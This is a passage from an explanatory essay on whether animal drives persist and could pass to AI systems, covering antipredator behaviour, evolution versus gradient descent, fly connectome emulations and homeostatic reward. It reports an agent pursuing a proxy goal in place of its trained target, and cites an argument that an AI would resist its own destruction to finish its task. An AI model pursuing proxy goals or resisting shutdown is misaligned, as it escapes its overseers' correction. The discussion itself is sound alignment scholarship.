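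Lahti and colleagues explain much of this by the burden a trait places on an animal. Venom resistance is a burden every day, with or without snakes, and the Lake Tahoe squirrels have lost nearly all of theirs. Wariness of snakes is almost no burden where there are no snakes, so there is little selection against it. The genes behind this wariness may also help build vision or the general capacity for fear, which the squirrels still need. Coss adds that snake recognition may depend on circuits that form early in development, when the growth of the visual cortex varies least from one animal to another.

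### Wallabies that lost their caution

Evidence from tammar wallabies seems at first to contradict the evidence from squirrels. These cat-sized relatives of the kangaroo feed at night in open grassland, and where there are predators, those in larger groups spend less time looking around and more time eating. Settlers took some from South Australia to Kawau Island in New Zealand about 130 years before Daniel Blumstein studied them, and people later moved some of their descendants to Rotorua on the North Island. Neither place had predators apart from the occasional dog or cat.

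Blumstein, Daniel and Springett (2004), in *A Test of the Multi-Predator Hypothesis*, compared the Rotorua wallabies with three Australian populations, using 442 night-time recordings. For groups of one to five animals, group size accounted for at least 87% of the variation in average feeding and watching times at each Australian site, but less than 1% at Rotorua.

The researchers then tested 15 wallabies trapped on Kawau. While a wallaby was eating grated carrot, a cart suddenly rolled out from behind a curtain. The cart was either empty or carried a stuffed cat, a stuffed fox, a stuffed wallaby or a foam model of a thylacine (an extinct, dog-like marsupial predator). Only the thylacine model disrupted feeding significantly more than the empty cart did, and its effect wasn't reliably different from the stuffed wallaby's. The thylacine model was also the largest object, so Blumstein and colleagues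 concluded that these animals had only a crude sense of danger, based on size.

Wallabies on Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, still reacted to foxes and cats after about 9,500 years without mammalian predators. According to Science News' *Whatever that is, it’s scary*, the sight of a stuffed fox made them thump their feet frantically.

| Population | Missing danger | Approximate time | What remained |
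|---|---|---|---|
| Ground squirrels, Lake Tahoe | Rattlesnakes and gopher snakes | 70,000 years or more | Snake recognition, but almost no venom resistance |
| Arctic ground squirrels | Snakes | 3 million years | Neither recognition nor venom resistance |
| Tammar wallabies, Kangaroo Island | Mammalian predators | 9,500 years | Reactions to fox and cat; less watching in larger groups |
| Tammar wallabies, New Zealand | Nearly all predators | 130 years | A weak reaction to large objects; no group-size effect |

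Blumstein (2006), in *The Multipredator Hypothesis and the Evolutionary Persistence of Antipredator Behavior*, proposes that defences against different predators share genes, or depend on genes that lie close together and tend to be inherited together. One remaining predator may then be enough to preserve defences against those that have gone, and Blumstein suggests that eagles play this role on Kangaroo Island. The Lake Tahoe squirrels fit the hypothesis, as they still face hawks and predatory mammals. But Arctic squirrels face them too and still lost their fear of snakes, so other predators seem only to slow the loss.

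The New Zealand wallabies may not have lost anything genetic. Blumstein and colleagues caught their subjects in the wild, where the Kawau animals had grown up without eagles. An attack by an eagle might prime a young wallaby to fear other things, much as squirrel monkeys feared snakes if they had been fed live insects while growing up, but not otherwise. If that is the explanation, a Kawau wallaby that grew up among eagles might be afraid of foxes. This kind of change can reverse quickly. Where wolves have returned, moose mothers that lose calves to them soon become more watchful.

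The group-size result comes from only four populations, and the statistical test for a difference between them fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Blumstein also acknowledges a later finding that living on an island may affect this behaviour more than the absence of predators does. So 130 years is enough for the behaviour to change, but the study doesn't establish that evolution changed it.

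### Why persistence in animals tells us little about machines

A squirrel at Lake Tahoe is wary of snakes because it inherited genes that make it so. Squirrels pass on these genes by default until mutations break them or the genes leave their carriers with fewer young. Old motivations therefore tend to persist, but only in a lineage that already has them. A newly built machine inherits no genome, so the persistence of a fear in squirrels for 70,000 years is no reason to expect it in a machine that hasn't acquired it by copying, design or learning.

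If an AI system did acquire a motivation, it wouldn't decay through mutation as an unused instinct does, because computers can copy a model's files exactly. But developers can retrain or replace a model without waiting for generations to pass. We therefore can't use the time spans for squirrels and wallabies to estimate how long the motivation would last.

The sugar and gull examples may apply more widely, since they don't depend on traits persisting across generations. They show that a system that responds to a cue can keep responding after the cue stops indicating what it used to. This could also be true of a machine, which is the basis of a much-disputed argument about AI training.

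### Is training an AI like evolving an animal?

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, summarises an argument from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument is that evolution optimised people purely for reproductive fitness, yet people don't mind wearing condoms, so there is no reason to expect training a language model to go any better.

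Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. Engineers score the network's output by how close it is to what they want, calculate which small change to each of the network's adjustable values would improve the score, make the changes, and repeat. Like natural selection, this process keeps whatever improves the score, and it doesn't require the resulting system to care about the score or about what the engineers hoped it would measure. A system might come to pursue something that went along with high scores in training, and the difference could stay hidden until the system had options that were absent from training, as contraception was absent when human motivations evolved.

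The AI researcher Quintin Pope had already argued against this use of evolution. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is mainly about a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities, but Pope applies the same reasoning to motives. He focuses on how much slower evolution is than the learning that happens within a lifetime. Evolution takes one step per generation, while a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, on Pope's rough figure of two per second. What the brain learned is then lost at death, except for what people pass on through culture. Gradient descent isn't split into a slow outer process and a fast inner one, because it adjusts the network itself at every step.

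In Pope's view, growing up in the ancestral world and growing up in the modern one are separate training runs with different data, rather than "training" followed by "deployment". The brain of a child who grows up with chocolate has been learning from modern food since birth, whereas a forager's child learned from fruit and roots. To repeat evolution's result, Pope argues, an AI developer would have to build a learner whose internal goals did not refer to human values, give it around a billion times more optimisation than the outer process had, and then never intervene.

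This is a strong objection to treating contraception as a forecast of how AI will behave. People, like the simulated agent that Singh and colleagues studied, never observe their own fitness. Nothing in a person's lifetime corrects their brain for having too few children, so it is not surprising that people don't aim to have as many as possible. AI developers can at least correct the behaviour they see.

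But the claim about separate training runs doesn't fit every case. Many women who first took the pill in the 1960s had grown up before it existed. They already had their desires when the pill arrived, and they acted on them in a way that no earlier generation could. Pope could reply, correctly, that adults go on learning, but most of these women didn't need new desires to see the attraction of the pill.

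His argument also doesn't show that direct training produces the intended motives. Byrnes, answering the forum question *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, agrees that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm for use within a lifetime. If learning within a lifetime is the better comparison for AI training, then AI researchers take the place of evolution, and training takes the place of growing up. Yet people don't simply want what their reward circuits reward. Many would refuse a drug they expected to feel wonderful, because they care about their families or their work. So reward and motive can diverge within a single lifetime, without two levels of optimisation.

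Others doubt that training an AI model is comparable to growing up. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, notes that a model has separate phases of training and use, which people don't obviously have, and that its training takes in text from the whole internet. If training corresponds to evolution, then what a model works out during a long task would correspond to lifetime learning. That would restore the two levels, though not the enormous imbalance Pope describes between them. Developers can also score the results of long tasks during training.

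Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because its deranged managers fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would never do that, so they have nothing to learn from it. In a reply quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz imagines that this company also dominated the market and made the world's most functional cars. Rivals might then want to know why it used landmines. Evolution did produce human intelligence, which is a reason to study how its results came about, but this doesn't supply the missing mechanism in AI training.

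Experiments on trained systems are better evidence than either analogy. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a test in which an agent had to reach a coin in a simple video game. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Gradient descent had adjusted the agent directly, without a genome or a second level of optimization, yet the agent had still learned to pursue a proxy for the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that divergence can happen in AI training. But we can't infer from this experiment, or from human evolution, how often it happens in large language models or how far their motives diverge.

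Even if an AI's motives do diverge, they needn't resemble an animal's. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes human love and friendship to features of natural selection that gradient descent lacks. Current AIs solve artificial problems and imitate human writing rather than finding mates in a band of hunter-gatherers. In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, another page accompanying the book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to avoid destruction because being destroyed would stop it from completing its task, as a wrecked robot can't fetch the coffee, and not because it has a survival instinct. Pope's position leaves more room for inheritance. He thinks current models get their values much more from their training data than from their architecture, and a large part of that data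 is text by people who had evolved motivations.

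## Copying a nervous system into a computer

The most direct way to give a machine an animal's motives would be to copy the animal's brain. A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular nervous system's activity and behaviour from its measured structure. If a rabbit's fear of foxes depends on how its neurons respond to one another, a program whose parts respond in the same way should avoid simulated foxes.

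This reasoning depends on functionalism, the view that a state counts as hunger or fear because of its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. The argument about the rabbit assembled atom by atom in a laboratory required only a weak version of this view, because that rabbit was still made of flesh. An emulation requires a stronger version, because it replaces neurons with silicon. Philosophers disagree about whether such a copy would feel anything, but a motive copied this way would clearly be a carry-over.

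Functionalism doesn't settle how much of the nervous system one has to copy. The post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, on the forum LessWrong, compares an emulation to software that runs an old Nintendo game on a laptop. The game behaves as it did on the original console because the software reproduces the logic of the console's hardware. For a brain, this would presumably include:

- which neurons connect to which (the connectome);
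- how strong each connection is, and whether it excites or inhibits;
- how each type of neuron responds to its inputs;
- hormones and other slow chemical signals, which can change how whole circuits respond;
- signals from the body, such as how much sugar is in the blood.

Electron microscopes show the first of these well and the others partly or not at all. Many of the slow signals pass between cells that share no synapse. *Aminergic and peptidergic modulation of insulin-producing cells in Drosophila* notes that a map of synapses therefore can't show them.

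### A fruit fly's brain in equations

In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. To make such a map, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, slice it thinly and photograph the slices. Software then traces the neurons through the images. According to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, people spent 33 person-years correcting the first version of FlyWire's map.

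Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier release of this map, with 127,400 neurons, into a working model. They treated every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total gets high enough:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

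g → g + w, whenever a neuron that connects to this one fires

Here v is the neuron's voltage, which drifts back to a resting value V_rest of −52 millivolts (mV) over a time T of about 20 milliseconds. The input g fades faster, over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds. The weight w is the number of synapses between the two neurons multiplied by 0.275 mV, with a minus sign if the sending neuron is inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron needs input through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to fire, or through fewer in quick succession.

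All the neurons share the same settings, and the researchers did not train the model. They chose the 0.275 mV value themselves and took the other settings from earlier work on flies.

The model's neurons stay inactive until someone stimulates them. Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the fly's mouthparts fire at average rates between 10 and 200 times a second, and recorded which other neurons became active. The number that responded rose from 45 at the lowest rate to 455 at the highest. One of them was MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube a fly extends to eat. The MN9 on the side opposite the sugar responded more strongly, which fits the way real flies bend the proboscis towards food.

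The sugar response is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the 0.275 mV constant so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 at roughly 80% of its maximum. To check whether the wiring mattered, they randomly shuffled the connection weights, keeping the overall distribution the same. MN9 responded in every run with the real weights and in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones. Because the constant suited the real wiring, it may have given that wiring some advantage, but such a large gap is hard to explain that way.

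Better evidence came from predictions that the researchers then tested in living flies. They bred flies in which red light switches on a single type of neuron, and tested 106 types from the brain's feeding region this way. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them also made the fly extend its proboscis. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, although someone who guessed "no effect" every time would have been right about 92.

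Some of the model's predictions were less obvious. Flies have a group of taste neurons, named Ir94e after a receptor they carry, which biologists had linked to an attraction to low salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Switching them on in real flies also made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water, but not to sugar water 20 times as concentrated.

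Grooming provided a separate test of the model. Flies groom their antennae when something touches them, and stimulating 147 touch-sensitive antennal neurons in the model activated the neurons already known to trigger this grooming. Two subgroups of these touch neurons connect directly to the same relay neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first subgroup would activate the relay neuron strongly, and recordings from flies matched this prediction.

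Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could check against real flies were correct. Excluding the red-light screen, where a guess of "no effect" would usually have been right, 84% were correct. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. The failures mostly involved neurons that seem to act through slow chemical signals or neurons that inhibit others, since inhibition can't show up in a network that is silent at rest.

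### Eon's embodied fly

Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains. In March 2026 Eon released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean off dust, and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The engineers joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of the fly's body with 87 joints. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the engineers' program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

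The connectome model helps select among actions such as going forward, turning, grooming and eating. Separate controllers, which engineers had already trained to imitate walking flies, work out how to move the six legs. The team also set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and concedes that such choices can be somewhat arbitrary. The video also shows activity in the fly's visual system, but the team calls it "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

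A viewer therefore can't tell from the video how much the brain model contributes. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the model with a short script that would produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward.

Eon says the model largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes, among other things. The team explains that hunger, satiety, arousal and mating state all alter how a real fly responds to the same stimulus. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said it was fair to call the fly "not a full blown copy", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

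### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton and John Tuthill, two neuroscientists whom Eon had once approached as collaborators, set out to show that a realistic walk proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has no legs.

The researchers sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, without regard to what those neurons normally detect. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints, rewarding it for reproducing the recorded movements of real walking flies. They did not change the connections between the worm's neurons. After training, the chimera walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination.

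A worm's nervous system contains no instructions for walking on six legs. The trained network had learned to walk and needed only a sufficiently varied signal from the worm. Because the training rewarded fly-like walking, the walking isn't evidence that the brain model resembles a fly's brain. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, therefore wants to see whether a model's internal activity, and not only its outputs, matches known biological patterns.

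Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, but they didn't try one, and a reviewer for the journal eLife asked for this control. Two other reviewers pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so their circuits might supply a useful rhythm for walking. One of these two doubted that the method would work as easily for behaviour such as navigating by sight. These objections limit what the experiment shows about worms, but they don't affect the main warning.

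The warning applies to the walking of Eon's fly, but much less to the original feeding result, because Shiu and colleagues didn't train a network to turn brain activity into movement. They stimulated simulated neurons that correspond to a real fly's sugar-detecting neurons, and recorded from the counterpart of a neuron that lifts the proboscis. The response nearly disappeared when they shuffled the connection weights between the simulated neurons.

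A later model extends this kind of control to movement. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from a newer map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They kept the settings of Shiu's model and linked the network to a simulated body with two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour behind walls. For comparison, the researchers rewired the network so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners.

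| Test | Measured wiring | Scrambled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar activates MN9 (Shiu and colleagues) | 100% of runs | 1% of runs |
| Sugar activates MN9 (Minnick and colleagues) | 1.9 spikes per second | 0 |
| Odour sources reached (Minnick and colleagues) | 95% | 18% |
| Worm connectome walks a fly's body (Brunton and colleagues) | Realistic walking | Not tested |

The legs still follow an invented rule that turns nerve activity into a ready-made stepping pattern. But the rewired flies used the same rule and mostly got lost, so the measured wiring must contribute something to finding the odour. When a successful fly's leg commands were replayed with its senses switched off, it reached only 2% of the sources, so the flies weren't just following a lucky route.

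The sugar response was more fragile. MN9 did not fire unless the sugar neurons fired faster than 100 times a second, and its response fell below the researchers' threshold when they added a little random background activity to every neuron. A living brain always has background activity, so this weakens the evidence that the model has captured feeding.

### Does the model ever get hungry?

Copying a fly's feeding circuit is not enough to copy its appetite. Hunger is a drive, so the response to the same drop of sugar should depend on how long the fly has gone without food. According to *A subset of octopaminergic neurons that promotes feeding initiation in Drosophila melanogaster*, real flies are more likely to extend their proboscis when the sugar is more concentrated or they have been starved for longer, and less likely when the sugar contains something bitter.

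Shiu's model reproduces two of these three effects. Stronger sugar signals make MN9 fire faster, and bitter signals suppress it. Testing the third would require giving the same sugar input to a simulated fly that has just eaten and to one that has starved for a day, but the model has no setting for hunger. Every run begins with all the neurons at rest, and nothing in the equations tracks what the fly has eaten, so the same sugar input always produces the same response, apart from random variation in the input's timing.

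Shiu's model behaves as if it were always thirsty, because its water-sensing neurons can activate MN9 on their own, as they do in a thirsty fly. Minnick's model behaves as if it were never thirsty, because its water-sensing neurons can't activate MN9 on their own. Neither model can change from one condition to the other.

*Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2022) traced the circuit in living flies and found that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons they connect to. A researcher could therefore imitate hunger by changing the model's input, making its sugar neurons fire faster. MN9 would probably then respond as it does in a hungry fly, but the researcher would be deciding when the simulated fly is hungry, whereas in a living fly a shortage of energy causes hunger through chemical signals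 such as neuropeptide F, which promotes feeding in both larvae and adults.

One of the model's mistakes suggests that these signals matter to the feeding circuit in particular. Flies need a type of neuron called Usnea to start feeding, but the model predicted that silencing it would make no difference. When the researchers blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea neurons alone, this impaired feeding, as silencing the neurons had. Usnea also connects back to the sugar and water sensors, and Shiu and colleagues think it may tune them. If so, the wiring map leaves out much of what Usnea does, even though it includes the neuron.

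Researchers have begun to add some of the missing parts. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added a rule to a version of Shiu's model so that dopamine weakens the connections that carry attraction to an odour. After 30 pairings of an odour with punishment, the neurons that promote approach responded to it with 0.3 spikes a second, down from 11.3, while their response to an unpaired odour changed little. But the model has no sensors for pain, so Asis had to deliver the punishment by stimulating the dopamine neurons directly. Sugar also didn't activate the reward neurons, at least with the settings he used, although he notes that other researchers have traced a path from sweet taste to those neurons in the original model.

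In this simulation, the copied wiring helped determine which odour the model learned to avoid, but the experimenter, Asis, determined that something bad had happened, which is part of what an innate reward function does. The result also concerns memory rather than a drive. The trained model responds differently to the odour because of what happened earlier, and would do so whether it was full or starving.

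A better test of copied hunger would start with a simulated fly whose body uses up energy. Its energy reserves would control the release of hormones and neuropeptides, whose effects would be based on measurements from real flies. Researchers would then compare its response to sugar after different periods without food. If the response strengthened at about the same rate as in a real fly, and nobody had fitted the model to that result, the drive may well have been copied. It would come more from design than from copying if an engineer had added a "hunger" variable and adjusted it until the responses matched.

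So far, researchers have copied reflex circuits, at least roughly. These circuits are fully inherited, because if the flies' ancestors had lived on something other than sugar, Shiu would have had different wiring to model. Minnick's simulated flies go a little beyond a single reaction, because they find their way around obstacles as they move towards an odour. But eating would not make them any less attracted to the smell of food. The review *Connectomes* describes simulations of this kind as twins of the wiring in a single state, which seems about right.

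### If someone emulated a human

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, and eventually a human brain, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. The fly results don't show that either project will succeed, so the argument that an emulation would have human motives applies only if a human brain can be emulated.

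Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described what the project would require in their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. Most participants in the workshop behind the report guessed that an emulation would need something between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations. Shiu's fly model is at the simple end of that range. The roadmap also includes a simulated body and environment.

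An emulation that reproduced everything that affects how a particular woman behaves would, almost by definition, want what she wanted. If she was afraid of dying and the copy wasn't, the copy would make different choices, and the emulation would have failed. The copy would have this fear whether she got it from her genes or acquired it as a child, because the scan would be of an adult brain that already had it.

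The economist Robin Hanson builds on this premise in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about an economy in which emulated people do most of the work. He expects these "ems" to love, compete and worry much as humans do, because engineers could learn to copy a brain long before they understood it well enough to redesign it. Hanson also advises Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he reposted a complaint by another adviser, Kenneth Hayworth, who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

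A copy might talk like the woman and still lack some of her motives. The fly models suggest this is possible, because they reproduce fast responses to taste and touch but leave out the slow chemistry of hunger. A human emulation that captured the cortex well but the hypothalamus and brainstem badly might keep her memories and opinions yet have little appetite or fear.

Success with flies is also a poor guide to how hard it would be to copy a human brain. Mineault explains that the wiring of a fly's brain is much the same from one fly to the next and determines much of what the brain does, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. Counting synapses may estimate their strength well enough to reproduce a reflex that every fly shares, but copying one woman's attachment to her children would probably require much more exact strengths.

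Even a perfect copy of a person's brain would depend on somebody else for its bodily signals. Software doesn't need food, but the emulated hypothalamus would still respond to simulated blood sugar and hormones. Whoever ran the program could hold these permanently at the levels that follow a good meal, so the copy might never feel hungry again even though it had inherited human hunger.

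## Designing drives on the animal model, and whether they need a living body

An engineer may be able to build a hungry machine without copying a brain, by working out what hunger does for an animal and writing a program that does the same job. LeCun and Hinton both have something like this in mind when they talk of building drives or instincts into AI. This approach needs much less biological detail than emulation because the engineer doesn't have to reproduce the neurons, but it also leaves more room to doubt that the result is really a drive.

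### Reward as a return to balance

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. A thermostat does something similar, but its response to an error is fixed, so it can't learn a better one. Reinforcement learning explains how an agent learns to get rewards, but not what counts as a reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines homeostasis with reinforcement learning by defining reward as a reduction in need.

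Every regulated variable has a set point, its ideal level. The drive D is the distance between the body's present state H and its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants that control how steeply the drive rises. If an outcome such as a meal changes the levels by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

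Suppose a robot has one variable, energy, with a set point of 10. If n = m = 1, its drive is the distance between its energy level and the set point. A meal adds 3 units. At level 4 the drive is 6, and eating brings the robot to level 7, where the drive is 3, so the meal gives a reward of +3. At level 10 the drive is 0, and eating brings the robot to level 13, where the drive is 3, so the same meal gives a reward of −3. The robot will learn to seek food when it is low on energy and avoid it when it is full.

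In this version, however, a starving robot values the meal no more than a mildly hungry one does. Keramati and Gutkin get a more animal-like hunger by making n greater than m, and m greater than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive for a single variable is the square of the distance:

| Energy before the meal | Reward with plain distance | Reward with squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +45 |
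| 4 | +3 | +27 |
| 7 | +3 | +9 |
| 8 | +1 | +3 |
| 9 | −1 | −3 |
| 10 | −3 | −9 |

With the same constants, one need can reduce the value of meeting another. Suppose the robot at level 4 is also 6 units short of water. Its drive is then √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9, and a meal lowers it only to 37.1. The meal is worth 13.8, about half of what it was worth when the robot wasn't thirsty.

Such a robot would not starve itself to enjoy a bigger meal, provided that it discounts future rewards, meaning that it gives them less weight the later they come. On the plain-distance version, the robot loses 9 points by letting its energy fall from 10 to 1, and gets 9 back by refilling. If rewards one step later count for 90% of their value, the refill is worth only 8.1, so the robot ends up 0.9 points worse off. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the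 most reward also minimises the discounted total of deviations from the set points. Without discounting, losses and recoveries cancel exactly, so an agent could stray dangerously far from its set points and recover with no effect on its total reward.

### What the model reproduces in animals

Animals often correct for a problem before it occurs, which a thermostat can't do. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

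Keramati and Gutkin gave simulated agents the same choice between starting to warm up and doing nothing when they saw the cue. Warming up led to smaller temperature deviations later, so the agents learned to do it, and they too overheated when the alcohol did not come. The theory also implies that an animal could learn an arbitrary action for the same purpose, such as pressing a lever for heat when a signal predicts cold.

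A second experiment separated the reward of drinking from its effect on thirst. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the birds soon switched to it, pecked quickly, and then slowed down as they had enough. For the other group, the same amount of water went straight into the stomach through a tube. These birds never switched to the yellow key, although it would have relieved their thirst. Yet when birds received water by both routes at once, they stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions.

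The model reproduces both results by assuming that an animal uses the taste and feel of a drink in its mouth to estimate how well the drink will meet its needs. This estimate determines the reward, but how thirsty the animal remains depends on the water that actually reaches its body. The same assumption explains the appeal of calorie-free sweeteners such as saccharin. A machine built this way could make the same kind of mistake with something other than food, because it would calculate its reward from sensor readings.

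An animal can't learn by experience that a body temperature of 45°C is fatal, so Keramati and Gutkin tested whether agents with no prior knowledge would avoid dangerous states. Each agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit closer or further away at each step. A long run of moves away from the set point is unlikely by chance, and each such move brings a penalty that makes the agent less likely to repeat it. One agent stayed within 40 units of its set point over a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, none strayed more than 61 units from theirs.

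So a machine could keep itself out of danger without any concept of death, much as Turner suggests that evolution gave people separate aversions to pain, suffocation and heights. But this works because the danger in the simulation comes on gradually. An agent learning about cliffs this way would get no small penalties as it approached the edge.

The model's agreement with animal data is good evidence that a simple rule can produce many of the effects of hunger and thirst, but weaker evidence about how brains produce them. In the model, hungry animals value food more, needs compete and the agent avoids risk only if n and m are chosen suitably, and the simulations match the general shape of each experiment's results. Later research has applied the theory to more specific cases, including salt-deprived animals in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent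 Dopamine Responding* and eating habits in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

A robot's builders may take the idea of this kind of hunger from animals, but the hunger is not a carry-over, because what the robot seeks depends on its own battery, as with the robot vacuum cleaner. A social drive would be a carry-over, since a machine has no need of its own for company or approval.

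### Choosing which human drives to install

Byrnes describes two ways to give motives to a future AI that learns roughly as a brain does. In the first, which he calls controlled AGI, the builders decide what the system should try to do, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, or doing whatever its user asks. They then choose its reward function and other safeguards to produce that goal.

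In the second, social-instinct AGI, the builders work out how the innate drives behind human social and moral feelings operate, and install an edited version. They wouldn't know exactly what the system would end up wanting. Their confidence would come from knowing the process, which in humans at least sometimes produces people who care about others. Hinton's proposal for maternal instincts would be an example. Any compassion that resulted would clearly be inherited from human evolution, because builders with different ancestors would have had different drives to copy.

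Byrnes thinks builders could leave out the drives they don't want by giving the same learning machinery a different steering subsystem. He also expects the social drives to be partly separable. He believes one innate circuit underlies jealousy and schadenfreude and another underlies compassion for friends, and he would be surprised if the two overlapped much. If they don't, an engineer might remove jealousy and schadenfreude and make compassion stronger than it is in any human.

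Yudkowsky similarly argues that people may come to hate those who treat them as inferior, but only because evolution built that reaction into human brains. A programmer would have to write it into an AI deliberately, and has no reason to. The same argument applies to kindness, and Byrnes uses it against the suggestion that people could make an AI safe by raising it in a loving family. He argues that a child responds to love because of innate machinery that a rock lacks and a wolf has in a different form. Byrnes thinks a family upbringing would probably work for an AI that already had human social instincts, though he doubts it would be necessary or practical.

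Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for a program whose reactions a programmer writes by hand, but less so for a language model, which could pick up resentful reactions from human writing without any programmer choosing to include them.

Even for hand-built drives, the plan depends on neuroscience that didn't exist when Byrnes last revised it, in July 2024. Nobody had worked out the circuits for compassion or spite, so the idea that the two are separate was a guess, and Byrnes called it premature. He warns, for example, that if a sense of fairness grows out of the same innate reactions as jealousy, an AI without jealousy might not care about fairness. He thinks researchers might realistically hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry that produces most of the behaviour.

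A system with a partial set of drives, no human childhood and perhaps ten times as many simulated neurons as a person would not be human in the relevant respects. This would weaken the best argument for designing drives on the animal model, which is that we know how humans turn out. The system's builders would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to form a conscience, and they don't have one.

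Byrnes still considers social instincts the more feasible option, since humans show that such instincts can work and nature contains no example of a controlled AGI. He recommends research on both approaches, which could be combined. But builders might not choose the kind instincts, as he expects competition to create pressure to replace generous systems with selfish, ruthless ones.

### An "artificial id"

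In the September preprint *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes adding a drive to today's language models. When a model works on a long task, rules in a surrounding program usually determine when it starts, retries and stops. Shkolnikov would replace some of these rules with an adaptive component, the id, which raises or lowers the priority of whatever the system is pursuing. A language model, acting as the ego, would work out how to pursue it. The names come from Freud, but the proposal doesn't rely on his psychology.

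Shkolnikov has not built this combined system. His experiment tests the more basic premise that useful direction can develop in something too simple to reason, without a reward that defines the task.

Shkolnikov simulated a bacterium-like body in a dish, steered by a controller, a rule with only twenty adjustable numbers. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body. The controllers receive no reward and no instruction to find food, but those that stay near it last longer and leave more copies. Each run had 2,048 lineages, and Shkolnikov repeated each condition with three random starting points.

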